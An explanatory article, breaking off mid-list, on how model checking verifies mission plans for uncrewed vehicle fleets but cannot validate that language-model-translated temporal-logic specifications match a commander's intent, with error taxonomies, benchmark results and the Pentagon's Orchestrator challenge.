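# Checking that a verified mission specification says what the commander meant

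## What model checking proves about a mission plan and what it leaves open

A mission specification is a logical formula that defines what uncrewed vehicles must do and avoid on a mission. Its advantage over written instructions is that a computer can reason about it exactly. A program called a model checker takes a plan and a formula and either proves that the plan satisfies the formula or produces a sequence of events in which the plan violates it.

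Model checking comes from hardware and software design, where engineers use it to find errors in systems too intricate to check by eye. *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two universities, proposed applying it to uncrewed aircraft. Several operators used to plan a single aircraft's mission, but one operator now plans for several aircraft at once and can easily lose track of how all their tasks and timings interact.

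Operators do not usually know temporal logic, so language models increasingly write the formulas for them. The commander gives an order in ordinary words. A program called the translator turns the order into a formula, which is the specification, and planning software looks for a plan that satisfies it. The intent is what the commander wants to happen and to be avoided, whether or not the commander put it into words. The operator, who tasks the vehicles and reviews the specification, may be the commander or someone else.

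A model checker performs verification, which means it determines with mathematical certainty whether a plan satisfies its specification. It cannot perform validation, which means checking that the specification matches the commander's intent, because it receives the specification as a formula and has no access to what the commander had in mind. A plan can therefore be proved to satisfy its specification and still send the vehicles to do something nobody wanted.

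### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "vehicle 1 is at waypoint 3". A trace is one possible course of events, written as a list of the propositions true at each step. Let w1 stand for "a vehicle is at waypoint 1", w2 for "a vehicle is at waypoint 2", and so on. A vehicle that starts at waypoint 2 and flies to waypoint 1 produces a trace that begins with w2 and continues with w1. In the theory, traces never end, so a vehicle that has finished its work stays or circles where it is.

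Linear temporal logic, or LTL, takes the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies" and adds a few operators about time.

| Operator | Meaning | Example order | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (always) | true at every step from now on | "Stay out of the restricted zone." | `G (not zone)` |
| F (eventually) | true now or at some later step | "Get to waypoint 3." | `F w3` |
| U (until) | the right side comes true at some step, and the left side is true at every step before it | "Go to waypoint 1, and keep off waypoint 2 until you have." | `(not w2) U w1` |
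| W (until, if ever) | as U, but the right side may never come true, and then the left side must stay true forever | "Do not cross the river unless headquarters clears you." | `(not cross) W cleared` |

The operator U differs slightly from the English word "until". `p U q` guarantees that q will happen, and it places no condition on p once q becomes true. English "until" is vaguer on both points. For example, telling someone to wait until the bus comes doesn't guarantee that a bus will come.

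Temporal operators can be nested. `F w3` requires at least one visit to waypoint 3, while `G F w3` requires that at every step another visit still lies ahead, so the visits never end. Humphrey and colleagues use the nested form for a patrol in which one aircraft keeps returning to waypoints 3, 4 and 5 while another visits 1, 2 and 6 once each.

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities such as distance, altitude or fuel, and puts time limits on its operators. An STL formula can require a vehicle to come within 50 metres of waypoint 3 in the next ten minutes, whereas plain LTL can only require it to get there eventually. Humphrey and colleagues used only LTL but expected mission planning to need languages with hard timing constraints.

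### What a model checker takes in and returns

Besides the formula, a model checker needs a model of what the vehicles can do. This is usually a finite transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, the moves allowed between them, a starting state, and a label on each state listing the propositions true there.

Aircraft move continuously, so modellers have to divide their movement into discrete states. Humphrey and colleagues did this for a small road network, using a time step of 60 seconds and neglecting acceleration. At a top speed of 90 km/h an aircraft covers 1.5 km in one step, so they placed points 1.5 km apart along the roads. Around each waypoint they placed eight more points at 45-degree intervals, half a kilometre out, the distance an aircraft covers in one step at the minimum speed of 30 km/h. With these extra points, a formula can also specify the direction from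 which an aircraft approaches its target.

The checker then examines every trace the model can produce. If all of them satisfy the formula, it reports that the formula holds. If any trace breaks the formula, the checker returns one as a counterexample, and the operator can step through it to see where the plan goes wrong. Suppose a plan lets a vehicle choose between two roads, one of which runs through the restricted zone, and the formula is `G (not zone)`. Ten simulated runs might all take the safe road, but the model checker will find the road through the zone because it examines every trace.

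The guarantee covers the model, and it extends to real aircraft only as far as the model resembles them. This model represents a restricted zone as the set of points inside it, so a road that crosses a corner of the zone between two points outside it would pass the check. Engineers can narrow such gaps with finer models and test a model against recorded flights, but they have no comparable recording of what the commander meant.

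The same tool can also write the plan. The procedure is to have the checker attempt a proof of the opposite of what one wants:

1. Build a model of everything the vehicles could do, without settling on any plan.
2. Take the specification, put "not" in front of it, and give the negated formula to the checker.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, that trace breaks the negated formula, which means that it satisfies the original one. It is a plan.
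4. If the checker instead proves the negated formula for every trace, then no plan in the model satisfies the specification, and the mission as specified is impossible.

Humphrey and colleagues tried this with NuSMV, a model checker that offers two search methods. One stores sets of states in compact structures called binary decision diagrams. The other uses a satisfiability solver, a general-purpose program for finding values that make a logical formula true. On a five-by-five grid with four aircraft and four constraints that kept pairs of them apart, the search took 492 seconds with decision diagrams and 0.277 seconds with the solver. Without the constraints, the solver was the slower method and the one more sensitive to the number of aircraft. The solver also requires a limit on plan length, which the researchers set at 40 steps in their larger benchmark, so a failed search there rules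 out only plans of up to 40 steps.

Validation matters more when a computer writes the plan. A person who draws a route by hand relies on some understanding of the mission, so if the formula is wrong, the route may well conflict with it, and the checker will report the conflict. A plan found by search provides no such independent check, because the search returns any trace that satisfies the formula, whether or not it matches what the commander had in mind. If the formula is wrong, the plan still satisfies it and the proof succeeds.

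### Three waypoints in order

Take the order "visit waypoints 1, 2 and 3 in order". A natural translation, and one that Humphrey and colleagues list among their standard patterns, is

`F (w1 and F (w2 and F w3))`

The formula means that at some step a vehicle is at waypoint 1, from then on a vehicle eventually reaches waypoint 2, and from then on one eventually reaches waypoint 3. A vehicle that visits waypoint 2, then 1, then 2 again, then 3 also satisfies the formula, even though the formula looks right.

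| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True at this step | w2 | w1 | w2 | w3 |

A vehicle is at waypoint 1 at step 1, and visits to waypoints 2 and 3 follow at steps 2 and 3. These visits satisfy the formula, which requires certain visits to come after others but does not forbid earlier ones, so step 0 makes no difference. We will call this the loose formula.

For an operator who wants the order kept more strictly, Humphrey and colleagues give another:

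`F w1 and F w2 and F w3 and ((not w2) U w1) and ((not w3) U w2)`

The formula is true only if all five parts are true. On the route 2, 1, 2, 3, the three F parts hold because a vehicle visits every waypoint. The part `(not w3) U w2` also holds, because a vehicle is at waypoint 2 at step 0 and there are no earlier steps at which w3 could be true. The part `(not w2) U w1` requires a step at which w1 is true, with w2 false at every earlier step. On this route, w1 is true only at step 1, but w2 is already true at step 0, so this part fails and the whole formula is false. On the route 1, 2, 3, every part holds.

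The strict formula requires the first visit to waypoint 1 to come no later than the first visit to waypoint 2, and the first visit to waypoint 2 to come no later than the first visit to waypoint 3. Any route that satisfies it therefore also satisfies the loose formula.

A model checker accepts the route 2, 1, 2, 3 under the loose formula and rejects it under the strict one. Both results are correct, but you have to know why the commander wanted the waypoints in that order to tell which one is useful. A commander could use the same words for different purposes. If a vehicle picks up medical supplies at waypoint 1 and delivers them to aid posts at waypoints 2 and 3 in turn, passing waypoint 2 early does no harm. But if the vehicle switches on a jammer at waypoint 1 to blind the radar covering waypoint 2, the commander chose that order precisely to keep it from passing waypoint 2 early.

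The stricter formula can rule out a sensible mission, so it isn't a safer default. If a vehicle is parked at waypoint 2 when the supply mission begins, and none is at waypoint 1, then `(not w2) U w1` is false from the start. No plan can satisfy the specification, and the planner reports the mission as impossible.

The strict formula doesn't capture everything that "in order" might mean either. Humphrey and colleagues point out that it allows vehicles to return to a waypoint, so 1, 2, 1, 3 is acceptable. To forbid returns to waypoint 1, they add the condition that once a vehicle has been there, no vehicle is there at any later step. With 60-second steps, a vehicle that circles waypoint 1 for two minutes violates this condition, and so does a second vehicle that passes through an hour later. Both ordering formulas are also satisfied if three aircraft arrive at the three waypoints in the same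 step. This is because w1, in the paper's notation, is true when any vehicle is at waypoint 1, and events in the current step can satisfy both F and U.

Even specialists' names for such patterns can suggest more than the formulas require. Humphrey and colleagues call their patrol of waypoints 3, 4 and 5 "recurrent sequencing". The formula requires the aircraft to keep visiting all three forever, but in any order, so an aircraft that repeatedly flew 5, 4, 3 would satisfy it.

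### Why validation does not reduce to another proof

A specification can differ from the commander's intent for two reasons. The commander's words may leave something out, as "in order" does in the examples above, or the translator may get the words wrong, for instance by confusing U with W. Even a perfect translator would not supply what the commander left out. The model checker cannot detect either kind of error, because it checks the plan only against the specification.

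No tool can prove that a specification matches the commander's intent in the way a model checker proves that a plan satisfies a specification. Such a proof would need the intent written as a formula, and that formula would be another specification in need of validation. At some point, a person who knows the intent has to examine a consequence of the formula, such as a paraphrase, an example, or a simulated flight. This evidence can be strong or weak, and it depends on how well people judge what they see, so it is never as conclusive as a proof.

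### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The US military is paying companies to build software that performs this translation for fleets of vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, opened a contest on 13 January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The contest offers up to $100 million in awards. Companies compete in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails a sprint drops out.

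The release describes an orchestrator as technology that turns a battlefield commander's intent, from voice, text or touch, into machine execution. In the terms used here, the software receives the order and has to infer the intent. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted people to command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. A temporal formula can express effects, constraints and timing. Priorities are harder to express, because a plan either satisfies an LTL formula or does not.

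The guidance to companies quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* includes sample orders, such as placing craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left". It also requires the software to work when communications are intermittent and to avoid giving operators false assumptions of control. Validation before launch matters more when contact is intermittent, because an operator who spots a misreading later may be unable to reach the vehicles.

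Language models have a deliberately narrow role in at least part of the contest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that two competing companies had partnered with OpenAI, whose technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets. According to The Decoder, defence officials worried about generative AI in weapons also wanted to confine it to translation. This limit keeps the model from controlling weapons, but verification of the plan does not cover the translation, and a mistake there carries into every later step. Strachan writes in *Team Players*, a trade-magazine article on the challenge, that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions, while robotic platforms need unambiguous tasking.

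On 19 November 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, describes software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains. The department will publish the results of the challenge when it is complete. Under the original guidance, the sprints were expected to take about six months, but ten months after the launch there was still no public account of which designs worked.

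Public documents do not show that any entrant uses temporal logic. The January release and the November announcement, as Newsroom America relays it, mention neither temporal logic nor model checking. NextGen Defense reports that an orchestrator from the company Scout AI "verifies mission plans" before it assigns roles to vehicles, but "verifies" could mean anything from a battery check to a proof. The problem of matching instructions to intent arises for any orchestrator, whatever its internal language, although methods that work on formulas would apply directly only to systems that use them.

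Another sample order that Breaking Defense quotes tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Its core is a W formula, which requires the vehicles to hold position until a threat crosses or new tasking arrives, if either ever does. With U in place of W, the specification would also require that a threat or new tasking eventually arrive. Vehicles that held position throughout a quiet day would then violate it, even though they had done what the commander wanted. The W formula allows the quiet day but, like the order, leaves open what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed, so any behaviour from that step on satisfies it.

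## The ways an order becomes the wrong formula

A translator might write U where W belongs in the Line Bravo order. This is one of a handful of mistakes that recur when people or programs turn orders into formulas. The table shows the main ones, each with an order short enough to check by eye. Heights are in metres.

| Error | Order | Wrong formula | Right formula | What follows from the wrong one |
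|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | "Keep watching the bridge." | `F watch` | `G watch` | One look at the bridge is enough, and the vehicles may then leave. |
| Wrong scope | "Whenever the radar is on, stay out of the valley." | `radar implies G (not valley)` | `G (radar implies not valley)` | If the radar is off at launch, the vehicles may fly through the valley later with the radar on. |
| Wrong order | "Keep the trucks off the bridge until the scout is across." | `(not across) W trucks` | `(not trucks) W across` | The scout may not get across before a truck is on the bridge. |
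| Wrong number or unit | "Stay below 500 feet." | `G (height < 500)` | `G (height < 152)` | The vehicles may climb to about 1,640 feet. |
| Wrong place or object | "Search the old mill." | `F search(mill_2)` | `F search(mill_1)` | The vehicles search another mill. |
| Omitted clause | "Get to the aid post and stay off the main road." | `F aid_post` | `F aid_post and G (not road)` | The vehicles may take the main road. |
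| Added assumption | "Photograph the depot." | `F (photo and F home)` | `F photo` | The vehicle must fly home afterwards, even if the commander wanted it to stay. |
| Unspoken constraint | "Get to the far bank." | `F bank` | `F bank and G (not range)` | The vehicles may cross a firing range that friendly troops are using. |

All of the wrong formulas are well-formed, so software that checks only grammar would accept them. Some are hard to spot even for a reader who knows the notation. In the radar example, both formulas contain the same propositions and operators and differ only in the position of G. A proposition outside every temporal operator refers to the first step alone, so the wrong formula depends on the radar only at launch.

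Language models rarely make syntax errors when translating requirements into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) sorted 137 errors from their failed translations into nine types, and only two were syntax errors. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. Badly formed propositions came next with 29, and 18 formulas lacked a necessary temporal operator. The model used the wrong operator in only six cases. One formula could contain several errors, and the types overlap, so the counts give only a rough ranking, but they suggest that a reviewer should look for missing parts before checking the parts that are there.

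A single requirement can go wrong in several ways at once. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, give an example from satellite control software. If the satellite is in inertial navigation mode and has had no signal from BeiDou, the Chinese counterpart of GPS, for more than 12.8 seconds, the computer must switch to the star tracker immediately. The right formula, in simplified notation, is

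`G ((inertial and no_signal and timer > 12.8) implies star_tracker)`

A typical result from nl2spec, an earlier translation tool that builds formulas in stages, is `G ((a and b) implies F c)`. The letters have no link to the satellite's variables, so the 12.8-second threshold is lost. The F also allows the computer to switch an hour later, although the requirement was to switch immediately.

Words can get lost before an order is translated into a formula. Many systems first have a language model mark the phrases that stand for propositions. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where GPT-4o also smoothed the sentence as it marked the phrases, and dropped the word "eventually". The program that wrote the formula from the smoothed sentence could not recover the missing word.

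Assumptions can also enter after translation, when a system repairs a formula that no flight can satisfy. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system that makes such repairs. A language model chooses whether to loosen a time limit or some other condition, and the system never loosens safety constraints. The system uses a language model because the mathematically smallest repair can weaken the task's purpose when the commander would gladly have given up the deadline instead. But the model's choice is still a guess about what the commander cares about, and the repaired formula is a new specification that nobody has validated.

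### Mistranslation, ambiguity and orders that miss the intent

The same wrong formula can have different causes. Suppose the commander says "search the old mill" and the vehicles search the wrong building. If the map shows only one old mill and the translator picked a different building, the order was clear and the translator made a mistake. If the map shows two old mills, the order was ambiguous and the translator guessed. If the commander misremembered and meant the granary, the translator may have translated the order correctly, because the order did not express the commander's intent.

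The cause of an error determines who can find it. Anyone who has the order and can understand the formula can detect a mistranslation by comparing the two, even if the commander is absent.

When an order is ambiguous, comparing it with the formula can't show whether the formula is right, because more than one formula fits the words. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) reports two common kinds of ambiguity in test sets for translators. The first concerns timing. An instruction to go first to one place and then to another may or may not forbid an earlier visit to the second place. The second kind concerns words that refer back to something earlier. One instruction forbids visiting place 1 before reaching place 2 and then continues, "after that, proceed to enter and remain there". "There" could mean either place, so where the robot ends up depends on the reading. A reviewer can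 notice that the words allow both readings, but only the commander knows which one was meant.

An order that fails to express the commander's intent is harder to catch, because the formula may match the order exactly. The commander may leave out a constraint that seemed too obvious to mention, such as keeping out of a range where friendly troops are firing. The commander may also misspeak, or give an order that is stricter than intended, such as "stay away from the river" when only the ford is dangerous. Checking the formula against the order will miss all of these errors. Someone who knows the intent has to see what the formula permits and object to it.

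### The Line Bravo order in full

The order that Breaking Defense quotes from the Orchestrator guidance contains all three kinds of problem. The vehicles are to stay where they are, "conserve battery" and wait for new tasking, unless a threat "crosses Line Bravo".

Let `hold` mean that every vehicle is holding position, and let `over` mean that a threat is now beyond the line. Three formulas look reasonable at first sight:

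- `hold W over` requires the vehicles to hold until a threat is over the line, if that ever happens.
- `hold U over` requires the same and also requires that a threat is over the line at some step.
- `G ((not over) implies hold)` requires the vehicles to hold at every step at which no threat is over the line.

The formulas agree on some courses of events and disagree on others:

| What happens | `hold W over` | `hold U over` | `G ((not over) implies hold)` |
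|---|---|---|---|
| No threat ever crosses, and the vehicles hold all day. | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| A threat crosses and stays. The vehicles hold until then and move afterwards. | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A threat crosses and withdraws. The vehicles move off and do not hold again. | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| A threat crosses, and the vehicles do nothing about it. | allowed | allowed | allowed |
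| No threat crosses. New tasking arrives, and the vehicles leave to carry it out. | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The U formula is a mistranslation because it requires a threat to come eventually, which "unless" does not imply. If the planner treats the threat's movements as outside its control, it reports that no plan can guarantee the formula, which alerts the operator. If it searches for any trace that satisfies the formula, in a model where threats move freely, it can return one in which a threat crosses the line, and the operator sees only that the planner has found a plan. If the model also lets the vehicles influence the threat, a plan can satisfy the specification by drawing the threat across the line, for instance by pulling the vehicles back.

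The order could mean that the first crossing ends the waiting for good, which is the W formula, or that the vehicles must hold whenever the area is clear, which is the G formula. Suppose an enemy scout vehicle crosses the line and leaves after two minutes. Under W, the vehicles no longer have to hold for the rest of the mission. Under G, they must hold again in the same step that the line becomes clear. If `hold` means standing still anywhere, they stop wherever the pursuit has taken them. If it means being at an assigned post, a vehicle two kilometres away cannot comply in one step, so a plan that satisfies the formula may have to keep the vehicles at their posts even while a threat is over the line.

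"Crosses" is also ambiguous. It describes an event, whereas `over` describes a state. With `over`, a threat already beyond the line at the start satisfies the W formula at step 0, so the vehicles never have to hold. A translator could instead define a proposition `crossing` that is true only in the step when a threat passes the line. Under the W formula, a threat that was beyond the line from the start would then not free the vehicles to move. Under the G formula, the vehicles could move for a single step after a crossing but would have to hold again in the next, with the threat still on their side of the line.

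All three formulas omit a clause. The vehicles are to wait for further tasking, so new tasking should release them, but under each formula a vehicle that leaves on new orders violates the specification. With `task` for "new tasking has arrived", the two readings of the exception become

`hold W (over or task)`

`((not over) implies hold) W task`

In the second formula, the standing rule applies until new tasking arrives, if it ever does. The omission is harmless if the software cancels the previous specification whenever a new order arrives. But if the software joins new orders to old ones with "and", a vehicle sent elsewhere must both move and hold, and the planner reports that the new mission is impossible.

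"Conserve battery" has no counterpart in any of these formulas. It is a preference and shouldn't become a constraint like the others. Among the plans that satisfy the rest of the order, the commander would like one that uses less energy. A translator can force this into LTL by inventing a threshold that the commander never gave. A mine-rover benchmark described below, for example, has a proposition `low_battery`, which is true when less than 30% of the charge is left. Under `G (not low_battery)`, a vehicle that wastes half its charge and stops at 31% satisfies the specification, while one that holds position all day and ends at 29% violates it. Planners handle preferences better as a quantity to minimise, separately from the formula. Even then, someone has to decide which part of the order takes priority when parts conflict, for instance when a boat can save power only by drifting off its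 position.

The last gap is in the order itself, which leaves open what the vehicles should do after a crossing. While a threat is over the line, all the formulas allow them to attack, follow, report, withdraw or stay where they are. A commander who gives this order surely has one of these in mind, perhaps because standing instructions cover it. A translator could add `G (over implies F report)`, which requires a report at some point after every crossing, or could just as easily add a formula that requires an attack. The report formula might be right, but the translator would be making up part of the order.

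### How often translators make mistakes

Researchers test translators on benchmarks, which are collections of orders with reference formulas supplied by people. The results depend heavily on which parts of translation the benchmark includes. Translation has three parts: marking the phrases that stand for propositions, working out how operators such as "always" and "until" connect them, and grounding, which means matching each phrase to an item in the vehicle's own list of places, objects and actions.

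In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) built VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that tests the parts of the translation process separately and together. They took 36 sentence patterns with matching formulas from the nl2spec benchmark, wrote seven more, and filled them with actions and objects from three invented settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue operation and a set of traffic lights. Each order comes with one trace that satisfies the reference formula and one that violates it. The wording of the warehouse orders often differs from the names in the system. For example, an order may say "long chair" for the object `bench`.

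When the researchers replaced the phrases with placeholders and tested only the logical structure, the translator NL2TL got every order right in all three settings. With real phrases, its score fell to between 46% and 60%, and nearly all of the loss came from grounding. The tests used small language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models, but the gap shows that testing structure alone can miss many errors.

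*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the grounding problem directly. It starts from a system signature, which lists the system's actions, places and objects, with the type of each. The program first chooses an action, such as `deliver`. The signature shows that `deliver` takes an item and a location, so the program next chooses one of the listed items and one of the listed locations. It can never choose a road as the item or a crate as the location, but it can still choose the wrong crate as the item.

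| Translator | Correct structure | Search and rescue, with names | Traffic lights, with names | Warehouse, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 95–99% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| Lang2LTL | 100% | 59.0% | 73.6% | 38.8% |
| GinSign | 100% | 93.4% | 98.3% | 95.0% |

Lang2LTL, an earlier system, matches phrases to names by similarity of meaning. This works poorly in the warehouse, where orders refer to objects in varied words that often differ from the system's names. GinSign scores much better, but it was trained on the same three settings it was tested on. When the researchers left one setting out of the training and tested on it, GinSign still chose places and objects with 94% to 97% accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the true labels it found, dropped to between 61% and 73%. GinSign also doesn't handle numbers or time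 limits, so it doesn't protect against confusing feet with metres.

The scores in the NL2TL row may even be too high. In the warehouse, the best grounding method matched every name in an order correctly only 13% of the time, but 46.2% of the finished formulas counted as correct. The end-to-end scores in the VLTL-Bench paper are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both example traces, so that is probably what they measure. A wrong formula can pass such a test. If an order allows three alternatives and the translator misnames one, the error goes undetected if neither trace involves that alternative.

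Real documents are harder to translate than sentence patterns. Ma and colleagues tested translators on the requirements for software that lets a satellite find the Sun again after losing its orientation. Experts could express 76 of the 79 requirements in LTL. GPT-4o, asked directly, got 27 of the 76 right, and nl2spec with the same model got 46. Their own system, AeroReq2LTL, got 67. It uses a dictionary that ties engineering terms to software variables, and it has the language model rewrite each requirement into a fixed sentence template, which ordinary rules then turn into a formula. Without the dictionary the system got 53 right, in part because it confused variables such as `flagSP` and `flagSPS`. Without the templates it got 41, mostly because conditions and temporal operators went missing. The dictionary came from eight earlier projects and engineers corrected it by hand, so a fleet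 with new vehicles and a new map would not start with one.

Newer models do much better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two large commercial models on three benchmarks and trained small models that run on a laptop or single-board computer.

| Benchmark | Orders | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best small trained model |
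|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands among numbered places and objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Nested formulas with structures absent from the small models' training | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Each commercial model ran only once, and GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort, so differences of a point or two between them mean little. All the models received a list of the propositions they could use, which removes much of the grounding problem. Even so, the best model got about one in eleven errands and a quarter of the nested formulas wrong.

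Small error rates add up over a mission. If a translator gets 97.2% of orders right and its errors are independent, it will get ten orders in a row right about 75% of the time. At 91% accuracy, that drops to 39%.

The column for small models matters for military vehicles because the software may eventually have to run without cloud access, according to the Orchestrator guidance that Breaking Defense quotes. Small models need training for the job. Schön and colleagues also tested 20 local models without further training, and none exceeded 58% on the errands or 34% on the rover commands.

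### Why the scores are hard to compare

Studies count correct answers differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The strict method, exact match, accepts a formula only if it has the same symbols as the reference. It rejects `not (F zone)` when the reference is `G (not zone)`, although both keep the vehicles out of the zone forever. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, therefore accept any formula equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. A program can check this. Schön and colleagues also test for equivalence. Ping and colleagues use exact match, but first convert both formulas to a standard form, which removes some of the harmless differences. A score of 85% by exact match may reflect a better translator than 88% by equivalence. Both methods count every wrong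 formula as one error, whether it sends a vehicle through a minefield or brings it home a step late.

The reference formulas also rest on conventions that conflict. One nl2spec example, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, is the sentence "If a holds then c is true until b". Its reference is `a implies (c U b)`, which applies only if a is true at the first step. VLTL-Bench took most of its patterns from nl2spec, but for a similar sentence that begins with "if", English and colleagues give a reference that puts the whole formula inside G, so it applies at every step. A translator that treats both sentences alike will get one of them wrong.

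The rover benchmark uses U for orders to stay out of one place until the vehicle reaches another. Schön and colleagues point out that a well-known 1999 collection of specification patterns uses W for the corresponding pattern. A translator that had learned the rover's convention would write the Line Bravo order as `hold U over`, which requires that a threat cross.

Saha and colleagues checked four widely used datasets by hand. They removed 18 pairs of orders and formulas because the reference formula was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed meaning on traces that end. In one dataset, 76 of the 100 test items appeared word for word in the training data. In two other datasets, they found 60 orders for which a strict and a loose reading of words such as "first" led to different formulas. The reference formulas consistently followed the loose reading, although nothing in the orders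 favoured it. They reworded seven other orders in which a word such as "there" could refer to two places, then scored several translators with and without the 60 ambiguous orders.

| Translator | Robot tasks, all | Robot tasks, unambiguous | Pattern sentences, all | Pattern sentences, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRule | 77.6% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| A language model shown five examples | 86.2% | 93.4% | 76.5% | 97.4% |
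| NeuroSTAR | 87.8% | 96.4% | 75.8% | 100.0% |

AdaRule beat the researchers' own system, NeuroSTAR, by three points on the full set of pattern sentences but trailed it by 18 points on the unambiguous ones. AdaRule derives guidelines from training examples, so it could learn which reading the people who wrote the references preferred. That raises its benchmark score but doesn't help with a commander who prefers the other reading. The 100% score applies only to orders from which the researchers had removed the ambiguity, and commanders will go on using ambiguous words like "first".

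The orders in these benchmarks are also short. The robot tasks average nine words. To test longer texts, Saha and colleagues gave 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, to four language-model translators (two models at two settings each). All four produced equivalent formulas for 87% of the robot tasks and 25% of the driving-law sections. Agreement does not prove that the formulas are right, but when they differ in meaning, at most one of those meanings can be what the legislators intended. A spoken order to a group of drones is closer in length to the robot tasks, but the standing rules that the drones must obey at the same time, with their exceptions and cross-references, are closer to the driving law.

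## Settling what the commander means before translation

If the commander never decided what the vehicles should do when they find a road blocked, nobody can say whether the formula handles that case correctly. Such questions are easiest to settle before translation, while everyone is still working in ordinary language. Armies already have ways of settling them between people, and some of these also work for mission specifications.

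### What an order contains

*The Warfighter Handbook* (2025), a US Army guide for leaders of small units, says a leader should extract from an order the essential task (with its time and place), the purpose, any other specified tasks, and the constraints. The leader also works out implied tasks, which the order does not mention but the specified tasks require. A separate paragraph of the order states the commander's intent. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) says that this intent gives the purpose, key tasks and desired end state, and that commanders keep it vague enough to let subordinates choose their methods.

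Suppose four drones are watching a river crossing when the commander orders: "Keep watching the crossing until another team relieves you, so that the engineers can bridge the river tonight. Stay off the east bank, and try to keep out of sight. I want the bridge open by dawn."

| Part of the order | Content | What it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep watching until relieved | A formula, `watch W relieved` |
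| Constraint | Stay off the east bank | A formula, `G (not east)` |
| Preference | Keep out of sight | A quantity to minimise, such as minutes in enemy view |
| End state | The bridge is open by dawn | A condition for people to check, since no drone plan can guarantee it |
| Purpose | Let the engineers bridge the river | Guidance for judgement when circumstances change |

The purpose matters most if the engineers find the bank too soft and move two kilometres upstream. A human scout who knew the purpose would probably follow them, or at least ask. The specification keeps the drones at the old crossing, and a model checker will confirm that they stay there. A translator could add a formula for this case, but only if someone had anticipated the move.

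Task verbs need care because many have technical definitions. In the handbook, to "secure" a bridge is to prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying it, while to "occupy" an area is to move in and control it without enemy opposition. If a translator turns "secure the bridge" into `F bridge`, the result is closer to "occupy" and captures only part of that meaning. To "fix" an enemy force is to keep it from moving for a specific period, so an order to fix an enemy is incomplete unless it states the period.

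Other parts of orders are already close to formulas. *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the Army's manual for infantry platoons and squads, requires a unit to get permission from higher headquarters before it withdraws from a strong point, which can be written as `(not withdraw) W permission`. The manual also has leaders set disengagement criteria, which define when a unit must break contact. In one example, when the enemy reaches a line on the map called Phase Line Cat, First Squad disengages, passes around Second Squad and moves to its next position. The Line Bravo order has a trigger of this kind but does not specify the action to take.

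Commanders' intent statements often omit the parts that would help most. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues analysed 35 such statements from US Army field exercises. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, compares their results with British and Australian surveys. Klein sorted the contents into seven parts: higher-level purpose, desired outcome, sequence of the plan, reasons for the plan, key decisions, anti-goals (outcomes to avoid), and constraints. Only eight statements gave the higher-level purpose, while more than a third of the content across all 35 described the plan, which appears elsewhere in the order. Klein suspected that these results were partly due to the exercises, which did not simulate the higher headquarters. Anti-goals appeared least often, although they are among the easiest parts to translate, usually as `G (not ...)`.

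### How well officers inferred their commanders' intent

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods tested how well intent passes down a chain of command. They reported the study in 2000. It involved four active-duty battalions, each with four company commanders, and it went as follows:

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included an intent statement.
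2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they then briefed back to the battalion commander. They had heard only that this was practice in developing orders.
3. An investigator wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's wider objectives. In the other, it had completed the mission with relative ease and had to decide what to do next. Both times, the intent statement gave enough information to guide the decision.
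4. The battalion commanders described the response they expected to each report.
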